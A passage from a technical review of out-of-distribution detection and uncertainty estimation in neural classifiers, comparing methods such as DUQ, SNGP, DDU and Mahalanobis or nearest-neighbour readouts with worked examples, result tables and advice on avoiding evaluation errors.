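Compact classes can also harm error detection. Suppose two inputs belong to the same class with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. A network trained only to pick the more likely class can give both inputs the same representation, but then no confidence score computed from that representation can distinguish them. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, proves that the loss determines which distinctions a representation needs. Under a loss that counts errors, it only needs to identify the most likely class, while under the log loss it needs to preserve the probabilities of all classes.

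Sevetlidis measured the difference on artificial data with two classes and five levels of difficulty in each, training some networks to predict the more likely class and others to predict its exact probability. Sevetlidis then used a probe to try to recover both the class and the difficulty level from the frozen representation. Random guessing would get both right 10% of the time.

| Training target | Narrow representation | Wide representation |
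|---|---|---|
| More likely class | 21.2% | 37.3% |
| Exact probability | 47.7% | 57.6% |

All four kinds of network preserved the class itself almost perfectly. The same pattern appeared in photographs of animals and plants. A probe identified the species in 54.2% of cases when the network had been trained on species, and in 42.9% when it had been trained only on families. With a narrow representation, the figure for family training fell to 31.5%.

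Ordinary classifiers fall somewhere between the two kinds of training. They use the log loss, which in theory preserves the probabilities, whereas Sevetlidis's class-trained networks received the most likely class as a noise-free label. But once a large network has memorised its training labels, every training example has a target of 1 for its own class, and merging the easy and hard examples no longer increases the training loss. Neural collapse also begins at this stage. Sevetlidis's study did not test unfamiliar inputs, and training on probabilities might not help with them, since a feature that reveals an unfamiliar input may be unrelated to the probabilities of the known classes.

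### Collapse in one layer and not in another

Harun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both kinds of representation by putting them in different layers. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, keeps representations spread out, and a two-layer projector then makes them compact before classification.

To spread out the encoder's representations, Harun and colleagues add a penalty based on nearest neighbours. For a batch of N representations z̄_n, rescaled to length 1, it is

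L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖

The penalty grows without limit as any two representations in the batch approach each other, so it discourages examples within a class from merging. The projector, by contrast, has frozen weights set to the equal-angle geometry of neural collapse, and it normalizes its output as Haas and colleagues do.

They trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. In VGG17, a convolutional network, classes were clustered more tightly in the projector (NC1 of 0.39) than in the encoder (2.18). The projector was also better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an FPR95 of 65.1% compared with 87.6% for the encoder. However, probes learned new classes better from the encoder, with an error rate of 41.9% compared with 66.4% from the projector. Classification error on the original classes was 12.6%, close to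 the 12.2% of an ordinary VGG17.

The gain in detection looks large partly because the baseline was poor. The ordinary VGG17 had an FPR95 of 94.9%, which is no better than chance, and the improved network still failed to flag about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The score used in these tests depends only on the logits. The projector cannot restore information the encoder has lost, but it can make the remaining information easier to use in that score. A distance computed in the encoder might have captured more of this information.

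Detection also did not consistently improve with greater collapse. A projector with one layer had a slightly lower NC1 than the one with two (0.375 against 0.393), but its FPR95 was higher, at 87.4%. In a small vision transformer, the method improved FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% although NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75. The design is a sensible way to avoid making one layer serve two purposes, but the results do not show that a lower NC1 is a reliable target.

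### Choosing for the inputs one expects

If the training data are varied and the unfamiliar inputs are ordinary photographs of other things, normalizing the representation is a reasonable first step. It needs almost no extra computation, and it improved most of Haas and colleagues' results. There is weaker evidence for adding a loss that clusters each class more tightly, such as CenterLoss, and Ray's experiment gives some reason to avoid it.

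Narrow training data require a different choice, because detecting images from another domain takes different information from detecting new classes in the same domain. In the 2025 experiments by Yang and colleagues, frozen DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 0.9% for other domains but 79.7% for classes held out from the same dataset. The Mahalanobis distance in the fine-tuned network had a lower but still poor FPR95 of 59.9% on held-out classes. Yang and colleagues use both models in turn. DINOv2 first rejects any image further from the training images than 99% of those images are from one another, and the fine-tuned network then checks the rest. With a nearest-neighbour score in the second step, this cut FPR95 for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left it at about 64% for held-out classes.

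The filter works less well when the training set contains outliers. The rock dataset includes a marble countertop, and images like this pushed the threshold so high that 52.5% of images from other domains got through. Lowering the acceptance rate from 99% to 98% reduced this to 27.9%. Running two models also takes more computation. The 2026 paper avoids this by using DINOv2 only during training, to teach the classifier some of the information it would otherwise discard. This lowered FPR95 for other domains by 11.6 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

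When the main concern is mistakes on familiar inputs, or new classes that closely resemble known ones, the representation has to keep fine distinctions within each class. Sevetlidis's results suggest training on the finest labels available and merging them afterwards. For example, a network trained to identify species can still predict the family by adding up the probabilities of the species in it.

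Before choosing, a practitioner can measure NC1, the effective rank per class and the share of total variance within classes. Held-out familiar data are better for this than the training set, where collapse is usually stronger. These measurements can help the practitioner choose a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class means and boundaries do better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or on the wider shape of the data do better in less collapsed ones. Using results from one architecture, they trained a simple model to recommend a score based on eight measures of collapse, then applied it to another architecture. Its recommendations came 55–80% closer to the best available score than the best single fixed choice did.

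Such measurements cannot replace a detection test, as the rock and food results show. A practitioner can hold out about a third of the known classes, train on the rest, and check separately how well the score detects the held-out classes, images from other sources, and ordinary errors. AUROC differences of one or two points mean little without several training runs, because Ray's five runs of the same method differed by up to 2.4 points.

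## Turning representations into a score and a decision

A readout is a rule that reduces a representation, which consists of hundreds of numbers, to the single score used to decide whether to answer or decline. It usually does this by comparing a new input's representation with those of the training inputs. Readouts differ mainly in how they summarise the training inputs. Some keep one centre or one Gaussian distribution per class, others fit a smooth function to all the data, and nearest-neighbour methods keep every training representation.

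### Distance to a class centre

As described earlier, DUQ scores an input by its largest kernel value, which falls with the distance to the nearest class centre e_c:

score = max_c K_c, with K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines the uncertainty as one minus this score. Dividing by n, the number of coordinates, means that only the average squared difference per coordinate matters. K_c is 0.61 if the typical difference is σ, 0.14 if it is 2σ, and 0.01 if it is 3σ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the σ that gave the highest validation accuracy. In their image experiments, this σ was 0.1.

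The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the kernel values need not add up to one and can all be close to zero. Most CIFAR-10 test images scored near 1, while the scores for images of house numbers were spread over the whole range.

A low score, though, can mean that an input is either ambiguous or unfamiliar. A handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 may lie 2σ from the centres of both classes and score 0.14, the same as an unfamiliar image 2σ from its nearest centre. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) criticise DUQ for this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the network can place the centres of easily confused classes close together, but they concede that DUQ has no formal way to tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

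### A Gaussian process layer

Liu and colleagues call their complete method the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It replaces the linear output layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before training, the covariance between the logits of two inputs is

σ² exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2)

so inputs with similar representations should have similar logits, and distant inputs tell the model nothing about each other. Far from all training data, the expected logit returns to zero and its variance reaches a maximum.

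An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row per training example, which takes about N³ operations, or 10¹⁴ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues approximate it with D random features:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(−W h(x) + b)

W and b contain random numbers that never change. The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) approximates the covariance above, and the logit is φ(x)ᵀβ, where training adjusts only β and the layers below. The uncertainty about β comes from a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the trained values and makes it narrow where the loss curves steeply. For two classes, the variance of the logit is

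v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x), with A = τI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, p_i is the model's probability for example i, and τ is a constant. Each example lowers the variance for inputs with similar features. Computing A takes one pass through the training data, which SNGP combines with the last round of training. The final probabilities are

softmax(logits / √(1 + πv/8))

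With logits of 4, 0 and 0, the top probability falls from 0.96 to 0.66 as the variance rises from 0.1 to 20. The variance works like a temperature that differs for each input. The amplitude σ scales all the variances, and Liu and colleagues fit it by minimising the log loss on a small held-out set of familiar data.

Both approximations have side effects. Cosines do not fade with distance, so with D = 1,024 the approximate covariance between distant inputs fluctuates around zero by about 1/√1,024, or 3% of its maximum. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues saw these fluctuations as small ripples in the prediction. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 for an example the model classifies with a probability of 0.5, but about 0.0001 at a probability of 0.9999. One example at 0.5 therefore counts as much as about 2,500 at 0.9999, so the variance could stay high among inputs the network has learned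 very well.

### One Gaussian per class

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether a constrained representation needs a special output layer at all. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains a normal softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, it computes the mean μ_k and the covariance Σ_k of each class's representations and adds up the resulting Gaussians:

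q(z) = Σ_k π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k)

where π_k is the class's share of the training data. A low density q marks an input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output shows whether the input is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues keep both numbers because the Gaussians that best describe where the data lie are generally not the ones that give the best class probabilities.

They tested the value of this separation by using models to select which digits a person should label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The model that selected digits with low density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. The one that used high softmax entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits and never got above about 50%.

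The exponent of each Gaussian contains the Mahalanobis distance M_k:

M_k(z)² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation z is from the class mean relative to how much the class varies in that direction. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), both coordinates have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The inverse of the covariance matrix then has 5/9 on the diagonal and −4/9 elsewhere. Two new inputs have representations P = (3, 3) and Q = (2, −2).

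| Input | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| P = (3, 3) | 9 + 9 = 18 | (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2 |
| Q = (2, −2) | 4 + 4 = 8 | (20 + 32 + 20)/9 = 8 |

Q is much more unusual for this class than P, even though P is further from the mean by Euclidean distance. The two coordinates normally rise and fall together in this class, and Q breaks that pattern, although each of its coordinates is less than one standard deviation from the mean. If the class is normally distributed, 37% of its members are further out than P by Mahalanobis distance, and only 1.8% are further out than Q.

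The best-known detector of this kind, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, uses one covariance matrix for all classes. To get competitive results, it also had to alter the inputs slightly, combine several layers and tune on unfamiliar data. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that it needed these steps because nothing constrained the representation.

Sharing the covariance matrix across classes helps when each class has few images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but the last representation of a WideResNet has 640 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class alone is not invertible. The alternative to sharing is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, which reduces the influence of variation unrelated to class.

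### Nearest neighbours, and what each readout costs

A Gaussian describes a class badly if the class has several clusters. If half the dogs lie near −3 and half near +3 along some direction, the fitted mean is 0, so the Gaussian has its highest density where there are no dogs. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by using the distance to the k-th closest training representation:

score = −‖z − z_(k)‖

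Many versions first rescale all representations to length 1. An input at 0 then correctly counts as far from every dog. But the model has to keep all the training representations and search through them.

The table shows roughly how many numbers each readout stores for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 640-dimensional representations and an ImageNet classifier with 2,048-dimensional ones. The counts are based on the assumptions that DUQ's centres have the same dimension as the representations and that SNGP uses 1,024 features and a single matrix A. Without shortcuts, scoring one input takes about one multiplication per stored number.

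| Readout | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Radial kernel (DUQ) | 4.1 million | 4.2 billion |
| Gaussian process layer (SNGP) | 1.7 million | 4.2 million |
| One Gaussian per class (DDU) | 4.1 million | 4.2 billion |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.4 million | 6.2 million |
| Nearest neighbours | 32 million | 2.6 billion |

On CIFAR-10, all of these methods add little computation compared with running the network. With 1,000 classes, using a separate matrix for each class adds much more. Liu and colleagues call methods such as DDU computationally prohibitive at that scale, but Mukhoti and colleagues ran DDU on ImageNet.

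### How SNGP and DDU performed

Liu and colleagues (2022) compare the complete SNGP with a plain network and an ensemble of ten networks, averaging results over ten training runs. The unfamiliar inputs are images from another dataset or, for CLINC150, requests outside its 150 classes. The text model is BERT, released in 2018.

| Training data | Measure | Plain network | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
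| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | 94.6% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 10.7% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | 79.9% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
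| ImageNet | ECE | 3.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| CLINC150 | Accuracy | 96.5% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| CLINC150 | AUROC, other requests | 89.7% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

SNGP improves calibration throughout and detects house numbers better than the ensemble. When the unfamiliar images resemble the training data, SNGP scores less than one point higher than the plain network, and the ensemble does better. The ensemble is also more accurate on every dataset. The two methods combine well, and an ensemble of ten SNGP networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored 96.7% at detecting house numbers and 92.0% at detecting CIFAR-100 images.

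The seven-point gain on CLINC150 is the largest AUROC gain in the table, but the plain network was scored by its softmax confidence. Monteiro and colleagues reached 97.0% on the same kind of test with the maximum logit of an unconstrained RoBERTa. The comparison is not controlled because the language models differ, but it suggests that a better scoring method alone might have produced much of the gain.

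Mukhoti and colleagues' results from 2021 come from the same type of WideResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 96.0% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
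| Ensemble of five, entropy | 96.6% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU roughly matches the ensemble in detecting unfamiliar images and needs only one network. But the two papers report different results for the methods they share. From Liu and colleagues' table to the DDU paper, SNGP's score on house numbers falls from 96.0% to 94.0%, while the ensemble's rises from 94.7% to 97.7%, even though the DDU paper's ensemble has half as many members. The papers used different training settings and different scores, and the resulting differences are as large as most of the gains they report. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, repeats a warning from Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

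All the methods have lower AUROCs on harder data. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence, the AUROC was 50.7% for a plain ResNet-50, 59.4% for DDU, and 55.5% for the better of two scores from a three-model ensemble.

### Reading an earlier layer

Both SNGP and DDU require someone to train the network with spectral normalization. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the network as it is and look for an earlier layer that has not yet merged the inputs of each class. Their procedure has four steps:

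1. For each layer, divide the variance within classes by the total variance. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapsed.
2. For each layer, measure how accurately one can classify validation inputs by their nearest class mean.
3. Choose the most accurate layer that has not collapsed.
4. Compress its output and fit one Gaussian per class for familiarity, plus a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation for the predictions.

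The compression is necessary because early layers are large. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the full covariance matrix of the chosen layer would be 131,072 by 131,072. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore ignore correlations between feature maps.

They trained networks on ordinary and ambiguous digits and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, improved from an AUROC of 93% to 100%. ResNet-18 stayed at 99%, the same score as with spectral normalization. They tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs only on this pair of datasets, which is an easy one. The experiment shows that an earlier layer can contain information that the last layer of a VGG-16 has lost, but it does not establish the paper's broader claim that the method matches or exceeds approaches that require retraining.

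On CIFAR-10, the method lowered a WideResNet's ECE from 2.3% to 0.5%, and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Temperature scaling would have been a fairer baseline, since it also leaves the network unchanged. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling brought a plain WideResNet's ECE to 0.85%.

### Several radial layers

*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) extends DUQ's idea from one radial layer to several. The method trains four or five radial layers on top of the final features of a frozen image model, such as DINOv2. Each layer measures how close its input is to each of a set of learned centres and passes a weighted sum of these measurements to the next layer.

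Stacking such layers can make the network confident about unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input is far from every centre, so the layer outputs almost zero. During training, the network can learn the shortcut of placing no centres near one class, whose inputs then also produce zeros, and recognising that class with a centre at zero in the last layer. It then confidently assigns every unfamiliar input to that class.

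Khanna and colleagues prevent this with a running factor that starts at 1. Each layer multiplies this factor by the strongest response of any centre, and the factor can recover by at most 5% from one layer to the next. If the strongest response is 0.1 in the first of four layers and 1 in the others, the final confidence is at most about 0.12. At first, the network learned to make some centres so wide that everything was close to them, which made the factor ineffective, so they also weakened the response of wide centres.

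The table compares AUROCs on the same DINOv2 features.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax | Radial layers | Nearest neighbours | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 86.7% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar | 90.3% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | Similar | 67.8% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet | Dissimilar | 73.0% | 92.6% | 94.7% | 96.3% |

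Across four datasets and two feature extractors, the radial layers beat softmax in all 16 comparisons and nearest neighbours in 14. But the relative Mahalanobis distance beats the radial layers in 14 of the 16, and it needs no training beyond estimating means and covariances. The relative Mahalanobis distance is therefore the better readout to try first with strong pretrained features.

### From a distance to a probability

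None of these distances or densities is a probability of being right. One can estimate that probability from held-out familiar inputs whose labels are known. For each input, one records the distance d and whether the answer was right, then fits a curve such as

P(right | d) = 1 / (1 + exp(ad − b))

by choosing a and b to minimise the log loss. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.1 and b = 5. Answers at a distance of 20 are then right 95% of the time, and those at 50 half the time. The first section's rule was to answer only if the probability exceeds ω/(1 + ω), where ω is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. For this curve, the rule becomes

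d < (b − ln ω) / a

The limit is 36 for ω = 4 and 28 for ω = 9. Before relying on this limit, one should sort other held-out inputs into bins by distance and check that the curve matches the accuracy in each bin.

This calculation covers only familiar inputs. To get the probability that an input is unfamiliar, one also needs the share r of unfamiliar inputs and the distribution of their distances, f_out, besides the distribution f_in for familiar inputs:

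P(unfamiliar | d) = r f_out(d) / (r f_out(d) + (1 − r) f_in(d))

Usually only f_in is available, so the practical alternative is to fix the false-alarm rate, for instance by setting the threshold at the distance that 99% of held-out familiar inputs stay below. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the true false-alarm rate will typically differ from the intended 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. The share of unfamiliar inputs this threshold catches is unknown until someone tests it on examples of them.

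With DDU, a user can first reject unfamiliar inputs by setting a minimum density, then reject doubtful answers among the rest by setting a minimum calibrated softmax probability.

### Rare unfamiliar inputs and the cost of false alarms

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 10% of the familiar inputs. It flags 90 unfamiliar inputs and 990 familiar ones, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, 90% would be correct. The detector is good by benchmark standards, with an AUROC of 96.5% if the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

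Yet using the detector may do more harm than good. Suppose the classifier gets 95% of the familiar inputs right and all the unfamiliar ones wrong, and ω is 4. Without the detector, the value V is (9,405 − 4 × 595)/10,000, or about 0.70. Declining the flagged inputs avoids 90 errors on unfamiliar inputs, but it also discards 990 familiar ones, about 940 of which the classifier would have got right. V falls to 0.66. At this threshold, the detector raises V only if ω is above 6.7.

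A stricter threshold works better. Under the same assumption of normal scores, the detector can catch about 50 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs with about 50 false alarms, and V rises to 0.72. The best threshold therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are in the application, which cannot be learned from a benchmark. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured accuracy after rejection on a mixture of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and about 26,000 house numbers, so 72% of the inputs were unfamiliar. A threshold that does well on that mixture would make the model decline far too often in an application where the share is 1%.

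### Errors that spoil the result

Several mistakes make a detector look better in testing than it will be in use, or make its threshold wrong.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Tuning on the unfamiliar data used for the final test | AUROC drops on a source that played no part in tuning |
| Letting batch normalization use averages from the test batch | An input's score changes with the other inputs in its batch |
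| Preprocessing familiar and unfamiliar images differently | AUROC drops once both go through the same steps |
| Setting the threshold on the training inputs | New familiar inputs cause more false alarms than planned |
| Leaving known classes in the "unfamiliar" test set | Many of the missed images turn out to show known classes |
| Keeping an old threshold after the data have changed | Flags increase, but reviewers find few unfamiliar inputs among them |

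Batch normalization can cause an easily overlooked error in testing. If a test batch consists entirely of unfamiliar images, its averages differ from those of the training data, and this difference reveals that the images are unfamiliar. In use, unfamiliar inputs mostly arrive one at a time, so van Amersfoort and colleagues fix the averages at their training values.

Tuning on the source of the test images is unfair because anyone who had those images in advance could train a classifier to recognise them. Tuning on a third dataset is fairer, but it can mislead. When clothing was the familiar data, DUQ's AUROC on pictures of letters was 94.6% with a gradient penalty of either 0.05 or 0.5. On handwritten digits, the actual test, it was 95.5% with a penalty of 0.05 but 93.2% with 0.5, below the 94.8% it reached without a penalty.

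Choosing among readouts after seeing the test results is a milder form of the same error. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, Liu and colleagues raised SNGP's AUROC from 96.0% to 98.4% by replacing softmax confidence with the Dempster–Shafer metric. Such a gain may well be real, but confirming it requires a source of unfamiliar inputs that nobody has used to choose the readout, its settings or the threshold.

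## Checking whether the constraint caused the improvement

Even a gain that repeats on fresh data may not come from the constraint. SNGP differs from a plain network in its spectral normalization, its output layer and its score. TAC adds trained projections to a classifier, and Monteiro and colleagues compared it mainly with scores that have no trained parts. Any of these differences could explain why such a method beats its baseline.

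### Changing one thing at a time

The basic experiment crosses the constraint with the readout. Here is an invented example, with AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs:

| | Softmax score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint off | 80% | 88% |
| Constraint on | 81% | 90% |

A paper that reports only the top left and bottom right cells shows a ten-point gain. Eight of those points come from the distance score alone, and the constraint adds the other two.

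All four cells have to use the same architecture. This matters most for spectral normalization, which gives a lower limit on distances only when combined with residual connections, so the unconstrained control needs those connections too. The training data, number of epochs and rule for choosing the final checkpoint should also match.

Researchers can check whether the constraint changed the network by measuring the largest singular values, or the distances between pairs of representations, with and without it. A limit as loose as the one in Liu and colleagues' WideResNet may leave many weights untouched. If the measurements are the same, the constraint did not cause the gain. Researchers can also vary the constraint's strength. If the constraint caused the gain, the gain should normally grow as the constraint tightens, then shrink once the network has too little freedom to learn.

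Both versions need several training runs, preferably in pairs that share a random seed. If d̄ is the average difference within n pairs and s is the standard deviation of those differences, then

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

If the paired differences have a standard deviation s of one AUROC point, the average gain must be at least 0.7 points to reach the usual 5% significance level with ten pairs, 1.2 points with five and 2.5 points with three. This calculation can't be done for Ray's CenterLoss experiment, which has five runs on one side and one on the other.

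The test data should include unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data (near OOD), others that do not (far OOD), and familiar inputs with gradually increasing damage. Pooling results across levels of damage can make a score look better than it is, so each level should be reported separately. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of clean images right and 50% of badly blurred ones, and the test set has equal numbers of each. A score that separates blurred images from clean ones but ranks answers at chance within each group has an AUROC for detecting errors of 78% on the pooled set, compared with 50% within each group.

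To test calibration, one can fit the curve from distance to probability on clean held-out data, as in the previous section, and then measure ECE at each level of damage without refitting. Refitting would hide the failure that the test is meant to find.

### Six methods under gradual corruption

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods that need only one pass through one network. DUQ, SNGP and DDU are designed to preserve distances, and the other three are designed to keep more information about the input in the representation. MIR trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the representation, DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart, and PostNet, by Charpentier and colleagues, learns a flexible probability density for each class along with the classifier. The baselines were softmax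 entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble.

All the classifiers used a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with results averaged over five runs. The researchers then tested the classifiers on copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity.

Postels and colleagues call the result "calibration", but they measured error detection, since most of these methods do not output probabilities. Besides AUROC, they use rAULC. To compute it, one sorts the answers from most to least certain and, at each step, divides the accuracy of the answers so far by the overall accuracy. One then averages these ratios, subtracts 1, and divides by the value for a perfect ordering, so that a perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one about 0. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. With three right answers and one wrong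 one, rAULC is 0.56 if the wrong answer comes third and −0.11 if it comes second.

The table gives AUROCs, apart from the first column of figures. The last two columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar: house numbers | Unfamiliar: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 78.2% | 76.2% | not reported | not reported |
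| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 86.6% | 81.8% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| DDU | 88.4% | 67.3% | 63.5% | 66.3% | 63.8% |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 77.3% | did not converge | 84.3% | 76.6% |
| MIR | 88.9% | 79.0% | 72.6% | 91.6% | 84.0% |
| DCU | 94.5% | 79.4% | 75.0% | 99.2% | 92.1% |
| PostNet | 88.2% | 78.4% | 74.3% | not reported | not reported |

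Methods that detected unfamiliar images well did not always detect errors well. DCU is the best method in both of the last two columns, but on corrupted images it is about level with softmax. Monte Carlo dropout does well on corrupted images but poorly in those two columns. Among the six single-pass methods, only SNGP beats softmax on both corrupted datasets, and it still trails dropout and the ensemble.

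SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalization but differ by 16 points on corrupted CIFAR-10, so the readout probably accounts for most of that gap. SNGP's score depends on the network's prediction, while DDU's density depends only on where the representation lies, which can be a familiar region even when the image is hard to classify. Postels and colleagues advise against using scores based purely on distance or density to judge whether an answer is right. That advice is fair for the density but a little unfair to DDU as a whole, since Mukhoti and colleagues meant the density to be used alongside softmax entropy.

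DDU's result on house numbers is harder to explain. Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 97.9% for the same task, 32 points higher. Their WideResNet classified 96.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.4% for the network here. DDU's results also varied across Postels and colleagues' five runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The backbone and training recipe evidently affect DDU's performance a great deal.

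These results do not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the study did not test SNGP or DDU without spectral normalization. The networks also differed in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the SNGP network was 2.1 points more accurate than the plain one and 5.1 points better at error detection. On CIFAR-100, where the two were equally accurate, the SNGP network was 2.6 points better at error detection.

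The choice of unfamiliar data also changes the ranking. On STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, the ensemble had an AUROC of 87.5% and no other method exceeded 75.2%. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble came second to last. STL-10 mostly tests whether a score detects a change in the source of the pictures, while CIFAR-100 tests whether it detects new classes.

### Does a stronger constraint help more?

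Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint in a smaller experiment. They trained DUQ, SNGP, DDU and MIR on handwritten digits at several strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For MIR, which does not constrain distances, the correlation between strength and rAULC was 0.76. For DUQ it was −0.83, so a stronger gradient penalty went with worse error detection. The correlations for SNGP and DDU were 0.58 and −0.30, but their signs are ambiguous because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint in these two methods. They conclude that the strength of distance-preserving constraints is not strongly related to the quality of the uncertainty, and suggest that distance between pixels is a poor measure of difference between images.

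That conclusion deserves some caution. The classifier was a small fully connected network with three hidden layers, and Postels and colleagues don't mention residual connections. Without them, spectral normalization would not have set a lower limit on distances, so the experiment would not have tested the theory. Rotation is also an odd way to damage images of digits, because it can turn one valid digit into another, such as a 6 into a 9.

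A second set of experiments used semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. On corrupted photographs, SNGP had an AUROC of 83.3% for detecting errors, compared with 81.5% for softmax and 84.6% for dropout. The researchers also trained the networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then tested them on scenes with rain and the sun below the horizon. In this test, softmax was marginally ahead of SNGP, at 85.4% against 85.3%, although the paper describes SNGP as consistently better. DDU fell to 46.7%, which means its certainty tended to be slightly higher for pixels it misclassified than for those it classified correctly.

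### Smoother networks, with everything else changed too

The effect of the constraint is easier to study if one freezes the network and fits the same readout to different versions of it. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, did this with three readouts:

- Orthonormal certificates are 32 linear functions of the representation. Training pushes their outputs towards zero on familiar inputs and keeps their weight vectors perpendicular to each other. A large output marks an input as unfamiliar, and no class labels are needed.
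- The orthogonal ensemble has 32 output layers on the same frozen network, with a penalty on similar weights. Its score is their disagreement, measured with the entropy formula from the first section.
- The covariance ensemble gives each output layer a small layer of its own and penalises correlations between the activations of these layers.

They fitted these readouts to four WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally. The other three, known as Carmon, Gowal and Rebuffi, were trained adversarially, on images altered to cause errors. Adversarial training acts as a strong smoothness constraint because it makes a network respond less to small changes in its input.

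| | Ordinary | Carmon | Gowal | Rebuffi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.0% | 89.7% | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Certificates, CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 61.3% |
| Certificates, house numbers | 83.9% | 62.2% | 50.9% | 57.7% |
| Orthogonal ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| Orthogonal ensemble, house numbers | 92.2% | 87.2% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Covariance ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.6% |
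| Covariance ensemble, house numbers | 94.6% | 90.8% | 91.9% | 89.3% |

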